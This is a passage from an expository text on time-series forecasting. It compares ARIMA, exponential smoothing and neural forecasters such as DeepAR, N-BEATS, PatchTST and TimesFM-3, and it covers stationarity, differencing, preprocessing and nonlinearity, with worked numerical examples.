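For long series, the Theta method also approaches an ARIMA model, the ARIMA(0,1,1) with drift, as *The Theta Model* shows in the documentation for statsmodels, a Python statistics package. Additive seasonal smoothing has ARIMA equivalents too, but they are unwieldy. For monthly data, they need error terms that go back a year or more, with coefficients that all depend on two or three smoothing weights. Gardner thinks it unlikely that anyone following Box and Jenkins's procedure would find most of these models.

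An ARIMA model and an exponential smoothing model with matching formulas may still differ once fitted, because they can allow different parameter values. A smoothing weight between 0 and 1 restricts $\theta_1$ to values between −1 and 0. An ARIMA(0,1,1) can also have a positive $\theta_1$, which corresponds to a smoothing weight above 1, so the level overshoots each new observation.

Exponential smoothing is not a special case of ARIMA, according to OTexts, though these equivalences once led many forecasters to treat it as one and therefore as not worth studying. An ARIMA model adds up past values and errors with fixed weights, while a multiplicative ETS model multiplies its components together, so no ARIMA model is equivalent to it. Taking logarithms before fitting an ARIMA model turns proportional swings into constant ones. The result is often close to the multiplicative ETS model but not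 equivalent to it.

Some ARIMA models also have no ETS equivalent. Every ETS model is non-stationary, which means roughly that its level can drift without being pulled back to a fixed value. The AR(1) with a mean of 100 is always pulled back to that mean, so no ETS model can reproduce it. ARMA models with irregular cycles have no ETS equivalent either. tsmodels' *tsets package*, the manual of another forecasting package, gives an ARIMA(2,0,2) as an example.

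Which family forecasts better can depend on the series. OTexts uses an automatic procedure to choose a model of each type for Australia's population, and repeatedly forecasts one year ahead as the history grows. The root mean squared error, the square root of the average squared miss, is about 77,000 people for ETS and 194,000 for ARIMA. For ten quarters of Australian cement production, ARIMA does slightly better, with an error of 216,000 tonnes compared with 222,000 for ETS. The ETS model chosen for the cement data has multiplicative errors and a multiplicative season, so it has no ARIMA equivalent.

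## How neural forecasters produce a forecast

An autoregression multiplies past values by fixed weights and adds them up. The simplest neural forecaster takes the same past values but puts them through a small network, so the effect of a value can depend on how large it is. Later designs handle long histories, thousands of series and uncertainty. The newest networks forecast a series without being fitted to it.

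### From an autoregression to a network

Faraway and Chatfield, in *Time series forecasting with neural networks*, fitted small networks to the monthly number of international airline passengers from 1949 to 1960. One network had two inputs, the value one month back and the value twelve months back, and two hidden units. A hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, then applies a fixed curve $g$, called the activation function. The forecast is a weighted sum of what the hidden units produce. With $p$ lags and $k$ hidden units, the equation is

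$$\hat y_t=c+\sum_{j=1}^{k}v_j\,g\!\left(b_j+\sum_{i=1}^{p}w_{ij}\,y_{t-i}\right)$$

Faraway and Chatfield used the logistic curve, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Many later networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $g(u)=\max(0,u)$, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

Take the earlier series with a mean of 100, and let $x$ be the distance of the last value from that mean. Two ReLU units are enough to treat highs and lows differently:

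$$\hat y=100+0.7\max(0,x)-0.3\max(0,-x)$$

After a value of 110, the forecast is 107, the same as the AR(1) model gave. After a value of 90, it is 97, whereas the AR(1) model would give 93. Low values return to the mean faster than high values, which a single autoregressive coefficient cannot reproduce.

If the units are linear, so that $g(u)=u$, the brackets multiply out:

$$\hat y_t=\Big(c+\sum_j v_jb_j\Big)+\sum_{i=1}^{p}\Big(\sum_j v_jw_{ij}\Big)y_{t-i}$$

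This is an AR(*p*) model with a roundabout way of writing its coefficients. The example above becomes $100+0.7x+0.3x$, which is the last value, so the network gives the naive forecast. Adding more linear units or layers would not change this.

### Training

A network learns from windows cut out of the history. If it takes twelve months as input and predicts the next one, the bicycle shop's 24 months provide twelve examples. The first uses months 1 to 12 to predict month 13, the second uses months 2 to 13 to predict month 14, and so on. A retailer with 24 months of history for each of 10,000 products has 120,000 examples for training one global network.

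A loss function, such as the average squared miss, measures how badly the current weights do on these examples. Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the computer works out the slope of the loss with respect to every weight and moves each weight a little way downhill:

$$w\leftarrow w-\eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The step size $\eta$ is called the learning rate. The AR(1) model fitted earlier to the distances 10, 7 and 5 has one weight, and its loss is the average of $(7-10w)^2$ and $(5-7w)^2$. At a weight of 0 the slope is −105, so a learning rate of 0.002 moves the weight to 0.21. The next two steps move it to 0.36 and 0.46, and further steps bring it closer to 0.70, the value that least squares gave directly.

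A network with hidden units has no such direct answer. Backpropagation computes all the slopes by applying the chain rule of calculus from the output back to the inputs. When there are many series, each step uses only a random batch of windows.

The starting weights are random and can affect the fitted weights. When Faraway and Chatfield refitted their two-unit network from different starting points, they found seven local minima, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. The fitted weights differed a lot between these minima. They therefore fitted every later model at least 50 times and kept the best fit. They also had to divide the passenger numbers by 100, because the fitting failed to converge sensibly on the original scale.

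Forecasters now tend to keep all the networks and combine their forecasts. The software described in R Documentation's *Neural Network Time Series Forecasts* trains 20 small networks from different starting weights and averages their forecasts. In *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022) trained 50 networks of each type they tested and took the median forecast.

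A network that trains for too long starts to fit the noise. To guard against this, the researcher holds back the last part of each history as a validation set and ends training when the loss on that set stops improving, a method called early stopping. The researcher can also use the validation set to choose the number of layers, the learning rate and other settings that gradient descent doesn't determine.

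### Recursive and direct forecasts

In recursive forecasting, a network trained to predict one step ahead can forecast further by treating its own forecast as the next observation, as an ARIMA model does. A direct forecaster has one output for each step of the horizon and produces them all at once. Faraway and Chatfield chose the recursive approach because it needs fewer weights.

Recursion carries early errors forward, as it does in ARIMA. In a nonlinear model, feeding back a single forecast can also make later forecasts wrong on average. Suppose the last value in the two-unit example is 100. The network forecasts 100 for the next value, and feeding that back gives 100 again. But if the next value is equally likely to be 110 or 90, the forecast after that would be 107 or 97, which average 102. Feeding back 100 misses this because the network responds differently to highs and lows. The AR(1)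 model avoids the problem because it is linear, so its two forecasts would be 107 and 93, which average 100.

Direct forecasting has no loop, so neither problem arises, but the designer has to fix the longest horizon before training. It also leaves fewer training examples. With twelve months of input and three of output, the bicycle shop's history yields ten windows instead of twelve.

### DeepAR: a recurrent network that outputs a distribution

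Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017) designed Amazon's DeepAR to forecast the sales of many products with one model. It still forecasts recursively, but feeds back random draws instead of a single forecast.

DeepAR is a recurrent network, meaning that it processes a series one step at a time and carries a state forward, much as exponential smoothing carries a level. The state $h_t$ is a list of numbers, and the network learns the rule for updating it:

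$$h_t=f(h_{t-1},\,y_{t-1},\,x_t)$$

The extra inputs $x_t$ are facts known in advance, such as the week of the year, the product category or a planned promotion. The function $f$ consists of layers of long short-term memory (LSTM) cells, whose learned gates control how much old state to keep and how much new input to let in. Exponential smoothing sets both with one fixed weight. For Amazon's weekly sales, DeepAR had three layers of 120 cells, took in 52 weeks of history and forecast the next 52.

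At every step the network turns its state into the parameters of a probability distribution. For a normal distribution these are

$$\mu_t=w_\mu^{\top}h_t+b_\mu,\qquad \sigma_t=\log\!\left(1+e^{\,w_\sigma^{\top}h_t+b_\sigma}\right)$$

and the second formula keeps the standard deviation positive. For sales counts, Salinas and colleagues used the negative binomial distribution, which covers whole numbers from zero upwards and allows a variance larger than the mean.

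Training maximises the likelihood of the actual values by minimising its negative logarithm, which is called the loss. The loss is higher when the forecast standard deviation is too small or too large. If the forecast mean for January is 28 bicycles and the shop sells 26, the loss is 2.24 for a standard deviation of 3, 2.92 for a standard deviation of 1 and 3.24 for a standard deviation of 10.

DeepAR first processes the known history. It then draws a random value from the January distribution, feeds that value back in as if it were the actual figure, draws a February value from the distribution that results, and continues to the end of the horizon. This gives one possible future. Salinas and colleagues drew 200 of them for each series, and the 90% quantile for a month is the level that 180 of the 200 paths are below in that month.

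The paths also preserve the dependence between months. To forecast a quarter's total, a forecaster adds up the quarter's months in each path and takes quantiles of the 200 sums. Salinas and colleagues tested whether this dependence mattered by shuffling the draws between paths, which left the forecast for each week unchanged but broke the dependence between weeks. Shuffling raised the loss at the 90% quantile by 10% for total sales over nine weeks.

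The network receives the actual previous value during training, but its own sampled values during forecasting. This mismatch causes serious problems in language generation, but Salinas and colleagues saw no harm from it in forecasting, and a standard remedy did not significantly improve accuracy.

A single network for all products also has to handle very different sales volumes. DeepAR divides each series by one plus its average. The shop's average over two years is 36.2, so December's 30 bicycles become 0.81, and a chain selling a hundred times as many would give almost the same value. Large sellers are rare, so training picks windows from them more often, in proportion to their size. On a set of about 40,000 Amazon products, these two steps lowered the network's average quantile loss from 17% above that of the strongest earlier method to 23% below it.

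### N-BEATS: blocks that pass on the remainder

N-BEATS (Oreshkin, Carpov and colleagues, 2019) takes in a whole window of history at once, two to seven times as long as the forecast horizon, and directly outputs a forecast for every step of the horizon. It has no recurrence and does not output a probability distribution.

The network is a chain of blocks. Each block has four ordinary layers of ReLU units followed by two outputs: a forecast of the future, and a "backcast", the block's reconstruction of the window it received. The next block receives only what the backcast failed to explain, and the final forecast is the sum of all the blocks' forecasts:

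$$x_{\ell+1}=x_\ell-\hat x_\ell,\qquad \hat y=\sum_\ell \hat y_\ell$$

Here is an invented example with a window of four values, a horizon of two and two blocks:

| | Window received | Backcast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block 1 | 11, 11, 15, 15 | 10, 12, 14, 16 | 18, 20 |
| Block 2 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1, −1 |
| Sum of forecasts | | | 19, 19 |

In this example, block 1 has captured a rising line and block 2 the zigzag around it. Blocks in real models rarely separate the two patterns this cleanly. In the generic version of N-BEATS, trend and seasonality can appear in either half of the chain, though another version restricts the blocks to trend-like and seasonal curves.

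Inside a block, the four layers produce a short list of coefficients, $\theta$. The block multiplies each coefficient by a learned curve and adds up the results, with separate coefficients and curves for the backcast and the forecast. For the forecast this is

$$\hat y_\ell=\sum_i\theta_{\ell,i}\,v_i$$

where every $v_i$ is a curve as long as the horizon. The curves stay the same for all series, while the coefficients depend on the window.

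Oreshkin and colleagues trained N-BEATS on batches of 1,024 windows. For each window, they picked a random series and a random forecast point near the end of its training history, then used the values after that point as the target. They held back the last forecast horizon of every series to decide how long to train, then retrained on the full history. The published forecast is the median of the forecasts from 180 networks, which differ in their starting weights, input window length and training loss (sMAPE, MASE or MAPE). Training one network on the 100,000 M4 series took between half an hour and two hours on a GPU.

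### Transformers that take a series in patches

The transformer is the architecture behind large language models. Its central operation, attention, lets every part of the input draw on every other part, with weights that depend on the contents. Language models apply attention to words or pieces of words. A single value in a time series, such as "30 bicycles", carries much less meaning than a word, so PatchTST, the model introduced in *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words* (Nie, Nguyen and colleagues, 2022), cuts the series into short stretches called patches and treats each patch as a word.

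PatchTST first rescales the window to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. It then splits the window into overlapping patches of 16 values, with a new patch starting every 8 values, so a window of 336 values gives 42 patches. It multiplies each patch by a learned matrix to turn it into a longer list of numbers, and adds another learned list that marks the patch's position.

In the attention step, the network computes a query, a key and a value for each patch, again by multiplying with learned matrices. The match between one patch's query and another's key determines how much of the other's value flows in:

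$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

Here $d$ is the length of a key, and the softmax turns the scaled matches into positive weights that add up to one. If a patch's scaled matches with three patches are 2, 0 and 0, the weights are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. Attention can give a stretch of history a large weight in one series and almost none in another, whereas an autoregression gives the value twelve months back the same coefficient every time.

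PatchTST passes the patches through several rounds of attention and ordinary layers, then joins the results, and one linear layer turns them into a forecast for the whole horizon. It is therefore a direct forecaster, and it is trained to minimise squared error.

Patches greatly reduce the computation attention requires. Attention makes 112,896 comparisons among 336 single values, but 1,764 among 42 patches. In Nie and colleagues' test on hourly data from 862 road sensors, patching cut training time from 10,040 seconds to 464 and mean squared error from 0.397 to 0.367.

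Larger patches can lose fast movements. In *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models*, Yu, Maddix and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Amazon's Chronos-Bolt with patches of 1 and 16 values and tested them on a slow wave combined with a fast one. The version with patches of 16 forecast the fast wave poorly. The researchers attribute this partly to that version's attention, which gave most of its weight to slowly changing patches.

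### TimesFM-3: forecasting without fitting

DeepAR, N-BEATS and PatchTST usually need training on data like the user's. *A decoder-only foundation model for time-series forecasting* (Das, Kong and colleagues, 2023) instead introduced TimesFM, a single patch transformer trained at Google for use on any series. Its training data included Google search volumes, about 300 billion hourly to monthly counts of Wikipedia page views, and three million artificial series. Some of the artificial series came from ARMA models, so TimesFM trained partly on the kind of data that classical models are designed to fit.

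TimesFM's attention is causal, meaning that a patch can draw only on itself and earlier patches. One series can therefore supply many training examples. In a single pass, the network predicts steps 33 to 160 from the first 32 values, steps 65 to 192 from the first 64, and so on. Because the user's horizon is not known when a general-purpose model is trained, Das and colleagues compromised between recursive and direct forecasting. They made the output patch 128 steps long, four times the input patch, so a 256-step forecast took two rounds instead of the eight needed with 32-step outputs.

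*TimesFM-3* (Jain and Sen, 2026) introduced the current version, which has 330 million weights. Google trained it on more than a trillion data points. Suppose the bicycle shop's owner gives the model the 24 monthly figures and asks for the next three.

The software first normalises the series using its own history, and removes a straight line if the trend is strong. It then cuts the series into patches of 32 values. The shop's history is shorter than one patch, so the software puts eight zeros in front and marks them as missing. A layer converts the patch into a list of 1,280 numbers.

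That list goes through 20 transformer layers. Some layers combine each patch with information from earlier patches of the same series. Others add information from other series for the same period, such as helmet sales or a calendar of planned discounts. With a single short series, the layers have little information to combine, so the forecast relies almost entirely on what the model learned in training.

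TimesFM-3 adds blank patches for the future and fills them all in a single pass, instead of forecasting in rounds as earlier versions did. Google Research's model card, *TimesFM 3.0 (PyTorch)*, gives the length of an output patch as 64 steps, so one patch is more than enough for the shop. For each month the network returns nine quantiles, from 10% to 90%, and the software converts them back into numbers of bicycles. The median is the point forecast. Ebrahim and El-Kotory note that the widest available interval is 80%.

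An ARIMA program would use the 24 figures to estimate coefficients, while TimesFM-3 uses them only as input. The owner does not have to specify that the data are monthly. In Ebrahim and El-Kotory's simulations, the classical methods received the correct seasonal period, while TimesFM-3 had to infer any seasonality from the values. The licence for the released weights covers only non-commercial use, so a business could not simply adopt them.

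Other current pretrained models follow much the same plan. *t0* (Meyer, Sole and colleagues, September 2026) describes two new models, with 102 and 256 million weights, and compares them with TimesFM-3, Chronos-2, TiRex-2 and Toto 2.0. Most of these use attention along the time axis, but TiRex-2 uses a modern relative of the LSTM. Sizes vary widely, and the largest Toto 2.0 has 2.45 billion weights.

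The models have also converged on quantiles as their output. The original Chronos rounded values into a fixed vocabulary and predicted the next one as a language model predicts a word. Yu and colleagues found that this kind of training pulls forecasts towards the average less strongly than training on squared error or quantile loss does, which can help with chaotic series. The first Toto produced sample paths, like DeepAR. Quantiles take less computation than sample paths, as Meyer and colleagues explain, but each one describes a single future step. If the shop's owner adds up the 90% quantiles for January, February and March, the sum will usually be too high to be the 90% quantile for the quarter, because it is unlikely that all three months will be that good.

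## What each model assumes about stationarity and linearity

Every forecasting model assumes that something stays the same between the history and the future. An ARMA model assumes this of the series' mean, variance and autocorrelations, and a neural network assumes it of the relationship between an input window and the values that follow. Networks can also represent nonlinear relationships, while ARMA models are linear. In practice, networks often need the same data preparation as ARMA models, and researchers have found it hard to show that ordinary business and economic series contain much nonlinearity that a model can use, so both differences may favour networks less than they seem to.

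### Stationary series

A series is stationary if its statistical properties do not change over time. ARMA models need a slightly weaker condition, which is that the mean and variance are constant and the covariance between two values depends only on how far apart they are. A trend violates this because the mean changes. So does a fixed seasonal pattern, because June then has a different mean from January.

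A stationary series can have irregular cycles. OTexts gives the example of the yearly number of lynx furs traded in Canada, which has obvious peaks and troughs. The lynx population grew until food ran short and then collapsed, but the series counts as stationary because nobody could predict far ahead when a collapse would come.

An AR(1) process is stationary if its coefficient $\phi$ lies between −1 and 1. The variance shows why. If the series has a constant variance $V$ and the errors have variance $\sigma^2$, each step must reproduce the same $V$:

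$$V=\phi^2V+\sigma^2,\qquad\text{so}\qquad V=\frac{\sigma^2}{1-\phi^2}$$

With a coefficient of 0.7, the series has about twice the variance of its errors. With a coefficient of 1, the series is a random walk. Its variance grows by $\sigma^2$ at every step, so no finite $V$ solves the equation. With a coefficient of 1.1, any gap between the series and its mean grows by 10% per step, so a gap of 10 becomes 31 after twelve steps.

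An ARMA model needs stationarity because it estimates one mean and one set of coefficients from the whole history and applies them to the future. For the bicycle shop, that mean would be about 36 a month, but if growth continued as before, the next year would average 42 a month. The yearly increases are a better target for the model because they stay between 3 and 5 with no visible trend.

### Testing whether to difference

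A random walk has what statisticians call a unit root, which for an AR(1) means a coefficient of exactly 1. The unit-root test in OTexts is the KPSS test, which Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin published in 1992. It starts by assuming that the series is stationary and looks for evidence against this. The computer subtracts the average $\bar y$ from every value and keeps a running total of the results:

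$$S_t=\sum_{i=1}^{t}(y_i-\bar y),\qquad \text{KPSS}=\frac{1}{T^2\hat\lambda^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T}S_t^2$$

Here $\hat\lambda^2$ is an estimate of the variance that allows for autocorrelation. The running total stays small if the series keeps crossing its average and becomes large if it spends long stretches on one side. For example, the values 9, 11, 9, 11 give running totals of −1, 0, −1, 0, whose squares add up to 2. The same values in the order 9, 9, 11, 11 give −1, −2, −1, 0, whose squares add up to 6.

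A KPSS test statistic above 0.463 is evidence against stationarity at the 5% level. In OTexts' example, Google's daily share price in 2015 scores 3.56, so it needs differencing. The daily changes score 0.099, which gives no reason to difference again. Automatic ARIMA software repeats the test and the differencing until the result is no longer significant.

The KPSS test assumes that a series is stationary, while the older Dickey–Fuller test assumes that it has a unit root. A short series seldom contains strong evidence against either assumption, so using the KPSS test tends to leave it undifferenced, and using the Dickey–Fuller test tends to lead to differencing.

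### The cost of a wrong choice

Suppose a series is white noise with variance $\sigma^2$ around a mean of 100. The best forecast is always 100, with an error variance of $\sigma^2$. A forecaster who differences the series and treats its changes as unpredictable will instead repeat the last value. The error then contains the noise in both the last value and the next one, so its variance is $2\sigma^2$.

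Needless differencing costs less when the series is persistent. For a stationary AR(1) with known parameters, the error variance $h$ steps ahead is $V(1-\phi^{2h})$. For the naive forecast, it is $2V(1-\phi^h)$. Dividing the second by the first gives

$$\frac{2(1-\phi^h)}{1-\phi^{2h}}=\frac{2}{1+\phi^h}$$

For a stationary first-order autoregression with a coefficient of 0.9, the naive forecast's mean squared error is 5% higher than the optimal forecast's one step ahead and 56% higher twelve steps ahead. At very long horizons, it approaches twice the optimal forecast's error.

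In practice, forecasters have to estimate the parameters, and this can reverse the result. Diebold and Kilian (1999), in *Unit Root Tests are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models*, simulated series that followed an AR(1) process around a trend, with values chosen to resemble US national output. The coefficients ranged from 0.5 to 1 and the histories from 25 to 1,000 observations. For each setting, they compared three strategies over 20,000 series: always differencing, never differencing, and following a Dickey–Fuller test.

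Never differencing worked badly on short, persistent series, even when the series was stationary around its trend. One reason is that least squares tends to underestimate the autoregressive coefficient in small samples. If a random walk is at 110 and the fitted model has a mean of 100 and a coefficient of 0.9, its forecast twelve steps ahead is 102.8, but the best forecast is 110. The estimate can also be above 1 by chance, which makes the forecasts diverge. Differencing avoids both errors by fixing the coefficient at 1.

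Following the test was about as accurate as always differencing, or more accurate, in almost every setting, and it beat never differencing in much of the range. It did worse for some series with coefficients around 0.9 to 0.97, which were stationary enough for differencing to hurt accuracy but too close to a random walk for the test to detect the difference. Diebold and Kilian's rule of thumb is to difference if the history is short or moderate and the series looks highly persistent.

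Results on real economic data fit this advice. *Unit roots in the Nelson-Plosser data* (1996) compared models with and without an imposed unit root on 14 annual US series. The unit-root model regularly forecast better at both short and long horizons.

Adding an ordinary difference to a seasonal one sometimes hardly changes forecast accuracy. In the OTexts example of Australian corticosteroid drug sales, it was unclear from the plots whether the series needed both. Over a two-year test, the best model without the ordinary difference had a root mean squared error of 0.0619, and the best model with it had 0.0622.

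### Why ETS needs no differencing

The level in simple smoothing is a random walk that moves by $\alpha\varepsilon_t$ each period, so the model treats wandering as normal behaviour. The variance of its forecast error $h$ steps ahead is

$$\sigma^2\left[1+(h-1)\alpha^2\right]$$

If one-step errors have a standard deviation of 5 and the smoothing weight is 0.3, the standard deviation of errors twelve steps ahead is about 7. A series from an ETS model with an undamped trend or a seasonal pattern drifts even more. OTexts notes that such a series needs two rounds of differencing to become stationary, while a series from any other ETS model needs one.

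An ETS user therefore never has to choose a number of differences, but ETS cannot represent the gradual return to a mean that an AR(1) can. ETS also assumes constant smoothing weights, so if a product's sales were erratic at launch and steady afterwards, the model fits one compromise weight to both periods.

### What networks need instead

Neural networks depend on the future resembling the past, although people often describe them as free of the stationarity assumption because their formulas don't specify a constant mean or variance. Training lowers the average loss on windows from the history, which helps with future windows only if similar inputs lead to similar outcomes.

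The logistic units in the small airline networks cannot output more than 1, so the forecast can never exceed its constant plus the sum of the positive weights. A series with an upward trend eventually passes that limit. ReLU units have no such limit, but outside the range of the training data the network extends whatever straight line it had at the edge, and there are no training data there to check the line against.

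Galindo Padilha, de Mattos Neto and Cruz (2026), in *Are We Really Benchmarking Forecasting Models?*, illustrate the effect of stationarity with an ARMA model and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a basic neural network. Both forecast a stationary AR(1) series well. When the series has a rising trend, both forecasts lag behind it because the training mean pulls them back. Both also drift away from a random walk.

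Early studies found that neural networks forecast better when researchers first removed seasonality or trend from the data. In 1999, Nelson, Hill, Remus and O'Connor trained networks on 68 monthly series from the first M competition, with and without seasonal adjustment. For the seasonal series, the networks trained on adjusted data were significantly more accurate. Zhang and Qi extended the test to trends in 2005, using simulated and real series. Their networks could not capture trend or seasonality well from raw data, and removing both beforehand worked best. These were small networks trained on one series at a time, so they had few examples of a seasonal pattern to learn from.

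Modern networks usually do some of this preparation themselves. PatchTST's rescaling of each window is an example of the best-known technique, reversible instance normalisation, or RevIN, which Kim and co-authors introduced in 2021. With $m$ for the window's mean and $s$ for its standard deviation, the rescaling and its reversal are

$$\tilde y_t=\frac{y_t-m}{s},\qquad \hat y_{T+h}=m+s\,\hat z_h$$

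where $\hat z_h$ is the network's output. RevIN can also apply a learned scale and shift to the normalised values, and reverses these at the end too. Here are three windows that look identical to the network:

| Window | Mean | Standard deviation | Network output | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 12, 14, 16 | 13 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 18 |
| 110, 112, 114, 116 | 113 | 2.24 | 2.24 | 118 |
| 100, 120, 140, 160 | 130 | 22.4 | 2.24 | 180 |

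A network that has learned to continue the first line can therefore continue the others, even if it was never trained on values above 20. Other designs scale the data differently. Catt (2026), in *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information*, trained N-BEATS on windows centred on their median and divided by their median absolute deviation, which makes the scaling less sensitive to a single extreme value.

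Normalisation helps least when the level shifts inside the window. If a shop's sales jump from 20 to 40 halfway through, the window's mean is 30, which matches neither half, and the network has to learn to give more weight to the later half. Normalisation also discards the absolute level of the series. A restaurant with 100 seats can't keep growing once it is nearly full, but after RevIN the network's input no longer shows how close the restaurant is to capacity.

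### How preprocessing changes the winner

If some models prepare the data internally and others don't, a comparison on raw data tests the preparation as much as the model. Galindo Padilha and colleagues measured how much this matters. They ran 11 models on about 29,000 quarterly, weekly, daily and hourly series from the M4, with 16 combinations of four reversible steps: a Box-Cox transformation (a family that includes the logarithm), an ordinary difference, a seasonal difference, and scaling to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. Nine of the models had these average MASE scores:

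| Model | Raw data | Scaled | Differenced | Differenced and scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARIMA | 2.35 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 2.20 |
| ETS | 2.25 | 2.18 | 2.40 | 2.34 |
| Theta | 2.22 | 2.22 | 2.60 | 2.60 |
| Linear regression on past values | 2.87 | 2.87 | 2.27 | 2.27 |
| MLP | 31.88 | 4.86 | 3.10 | 2.21 |
| N-BEATS | 4.65 | 4.86 | 5.91 | 5.80 |
| PatchTST | 2.77 | 2.66 | 3.16 | 3.04 |
| Informer (an early transformer) | 106.75 | 5.51 | 3.12 | 2.25 |
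| Chronos-2, trained only on artificial series | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.09 | 2.09 |

On raw data, the classical models beat the MLP by a factor of fourteen. After differencing and scaling, the MLP matches ARIMA and beats ETS and Theta. The same steps make Theta and PatchTST worse, because both already handle a changing level. Even the pretrained Chronos-2 gains from differencing, and it reaches the lowest score of any model under any of the 16 combinations.

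Too much preparation does far more damage than too little. Applying both kinds of differencing raises Theta's score from 2.22 to 4.47, and adding the Box-Cox step raises it to almost 30,000. Many of the series have no seasonal pattern, so seasonal differencing only amplifies their noise, and reversing the Box-Cox transformation then magnifies the errors exponentially.

Choosing the best combination separately for each series moves the MLP from near the bottom of the average ranking to the top. A forecaster could not make this choice in practice because it uses the test results, so the gains of 27% to 87% across models are an upper limit. The study also puts the larger networks at a disadvantage, because Galindo Padilha and colleagues did not tune any model and used an input window of only four values for the quarterly series, which make up more than four fifths of the data. A window that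 short leaves a patch transformer almost no history to use. The scores are good evidence that preprocessing can reorder a ranking, but they don't reliably show how PatchTST or N-BEATS compares with ARIMA at its best.

### Wold's theorem

ARMA models have a theoretical argument in their favour that seems to cover every stationary series. In 1938 the statistician Herman Wold proved that any such series is the sum of two parts:

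$$y_t=\eta_t+\sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\psi_j\,\varepsilon_{t-j},\qquad \psi_0=1,\qquad \sum_{j=0}^{\infty}\psi_j^2<\infty$$

The part $\eta_t$ can be predicted perfectly as a weighted sum of past values. Examples are a constant mean and a sine wave that never changes. The rest is a moving average of infinitely many past errors, where $\varepsilon_t$ is the error of the best linear forecast one step ahead. For an AR(1) with a coefficient of 0.7, the weights $\psi_j$ are 1, 0.7, 0.49 and so on. Short ARMA models can approximate many other sequences of weights.

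An ARMA model can miss predictable structure in a stationary series. In the theorem, the errors $\varepsilon_t$ are uncorrelated, which means that no weighted sum of past errors helps to predict the next one. They need not be independent, however, so some other function of the past might predict them very well. The theorem also does not guarantee that a short ARMA model comes close to the infinite sum, or that a short history is enough to estimate such a model.

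### A predictable series with no autocorrelation

The logistic map is an extreme case. Each value follows exactly from the previous one, without any noise:

$$x_{t+1}=4x_t(1-x_t)$$

The series starts at 0.2 and continues 0.64, 0.92, 0.29, 0.82, 0.59. In the lecture notes *Time Series II*, Wingreen (2011) points out that the series looks noisy and has the same autocorrelation function as pure measurement noise.

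This happens because the rule gives $x$ and $1-x$ the same next value. For example, 0.2 and 0.8 both lead to 0.64. In the long run, the series visits both sides of its mean, 0.5, equally often. A value 0.3 below the mean and a value 0.3 above it are followed by the same values, so their contributions to the covariance cancel. This holds at every lag, because two paths that reach the same value at the same step are identical from then on.

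With no autocorrelation to use, the best ARMA forecast is the mean, 0.5, every time. Its mean squared error is 0.125, the variance of the series. Wold's theorem still applies. The errors are simply the distances from the mean, $\varepsilon_t=x_t-0.5$, and they are uncorrelated. They are also completely predictable, since substituting into the rule gives

$$\varepsilon_{t+1}=0.5-4\varepsilon_t^2$$

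A network can approximate the rule with four ReLU units, which join points on the parabola with straight lines:

$$\hat x_{t+1}=3\max(0,x_t)-2\max(0,x_t-0.25)-2\max(0,x_t-0.5)-2\max(0,x_t-0.75)$$

Its one-step forecasts never miss by more than 0.0625:

| Actual next value | 0.640 | 0.922 | 0.289 | 0.822 | 0.585 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARMA forecast | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Network forecast | 0.600 | 0.860 | 0.235 | 0.789 | 0.534 |

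These weights come from geometry, but gradient descent can find similar ones from examples. The advantage disappears at longer horizons because the logistic map is chaotic and small errors grow quickly. Even with the exact rule, starting from 0.201 instead of 0.2 changes the value eight steps later from 0.40 to 0.13. Far enough ahead, the mean is again about the best possible forecast.

Some classical models are nonlinear, including multiplicative ETS. If its level rises by 10, the forecast rises by 7 in a month with a seasonal factor of 0.7 and by 13 in a month with a factor of 1.3. But the formula fixes this nonlinearity in advance, and no choice of smoothing weights would make the model follow the logistic map.

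### How much nonlinearity real series contain

In the late 1990s, Stock and Watson forecast 215 monthly US macroeconomic series covering 1959 to 1996 with 49 methods, including autoregressions, exponential smoothing, neural networks and smooth transition autoregressions, whose coefficients change gradually with the state of the economy. Each forecast used only data from before its date. The best single method overall was a linear autoregression that used a unit-root test to decide whether to difference the series. Combining its forecasts with those from other methods improved the results. Each network learned from a single series of at most 456 months, so the test shows that nonlinearity was hard to exploit under those conditions, not that it was absent.

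In 2003, Zhang proposed a hybrid that fits an ARIMA model, trains a small neural network to predict that model's errors from its earlier errors, and adds the two forecasts. On the logistic map, the ARIMA model would contribute the mean and the network everything else. Zhang tested the hybrid on sunspots, Canadian lynx and the exchange rate between the pound and the dollar, and it had a lower mean squared error than either model alone. Three series are little evidence, however, and the sunspot and lynx data had long been standard examples of nonlinear cycles.

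Catt calculated autocorrelation and auto mutual information from the histories of 47,992 monthly M4 series and tested how well each measure ranked the series by later forecast accuracy. Auto mutual information measures how much one value reveals about a later one. It is zero only if the two are independent, so it detects nonlinear links that autocorrelation misses. For N-BEATS, the rank correlation was 0.126 with mutual information and 0.112 with autocorrelation. For ETS, the figures were 0.112 and 0.093.

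Mutual information thus adds a little, but no more for the flexible N-BEATS network than for ETS. If much of N-BEATS's accuracy came from nonlinear links, one would expect mutual information to add more for it than for ETS. But Catt's measure uses only one past value at a time, so it misses patterns that depend on a combination of values. Many of the series also have trends, which raise both measures and may hide differences between them.

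### The linear model that beat transformers

By 2022, researchers had published a string of transformers for long-horizon forecasting. Zeng and co-authors compared five of them with a model that has no hidden units at all. It computes each future value as its own weighted sum of the window:

$$\hat y_{T+h}=b_h+\sum_{i=1}^{L}w_{h,i}\,y_{T+1-i}$$

This is a direct linear autoregression, with 32,256 weights for a window of 336 values and a horizon of 96. One variant subtracts the last value from the window and adds it back to the forecast, which deals with shifts in level much as differencing does. On nine public data sets, including electricity use, road traffic and weather, the linear models beat the transformers, often by a wide margin. Zeng and co-authors also shuffled the order of the input values in the exchange-rate data. The transformers were about as accurate as before, which suggested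 that they made little use of the order.

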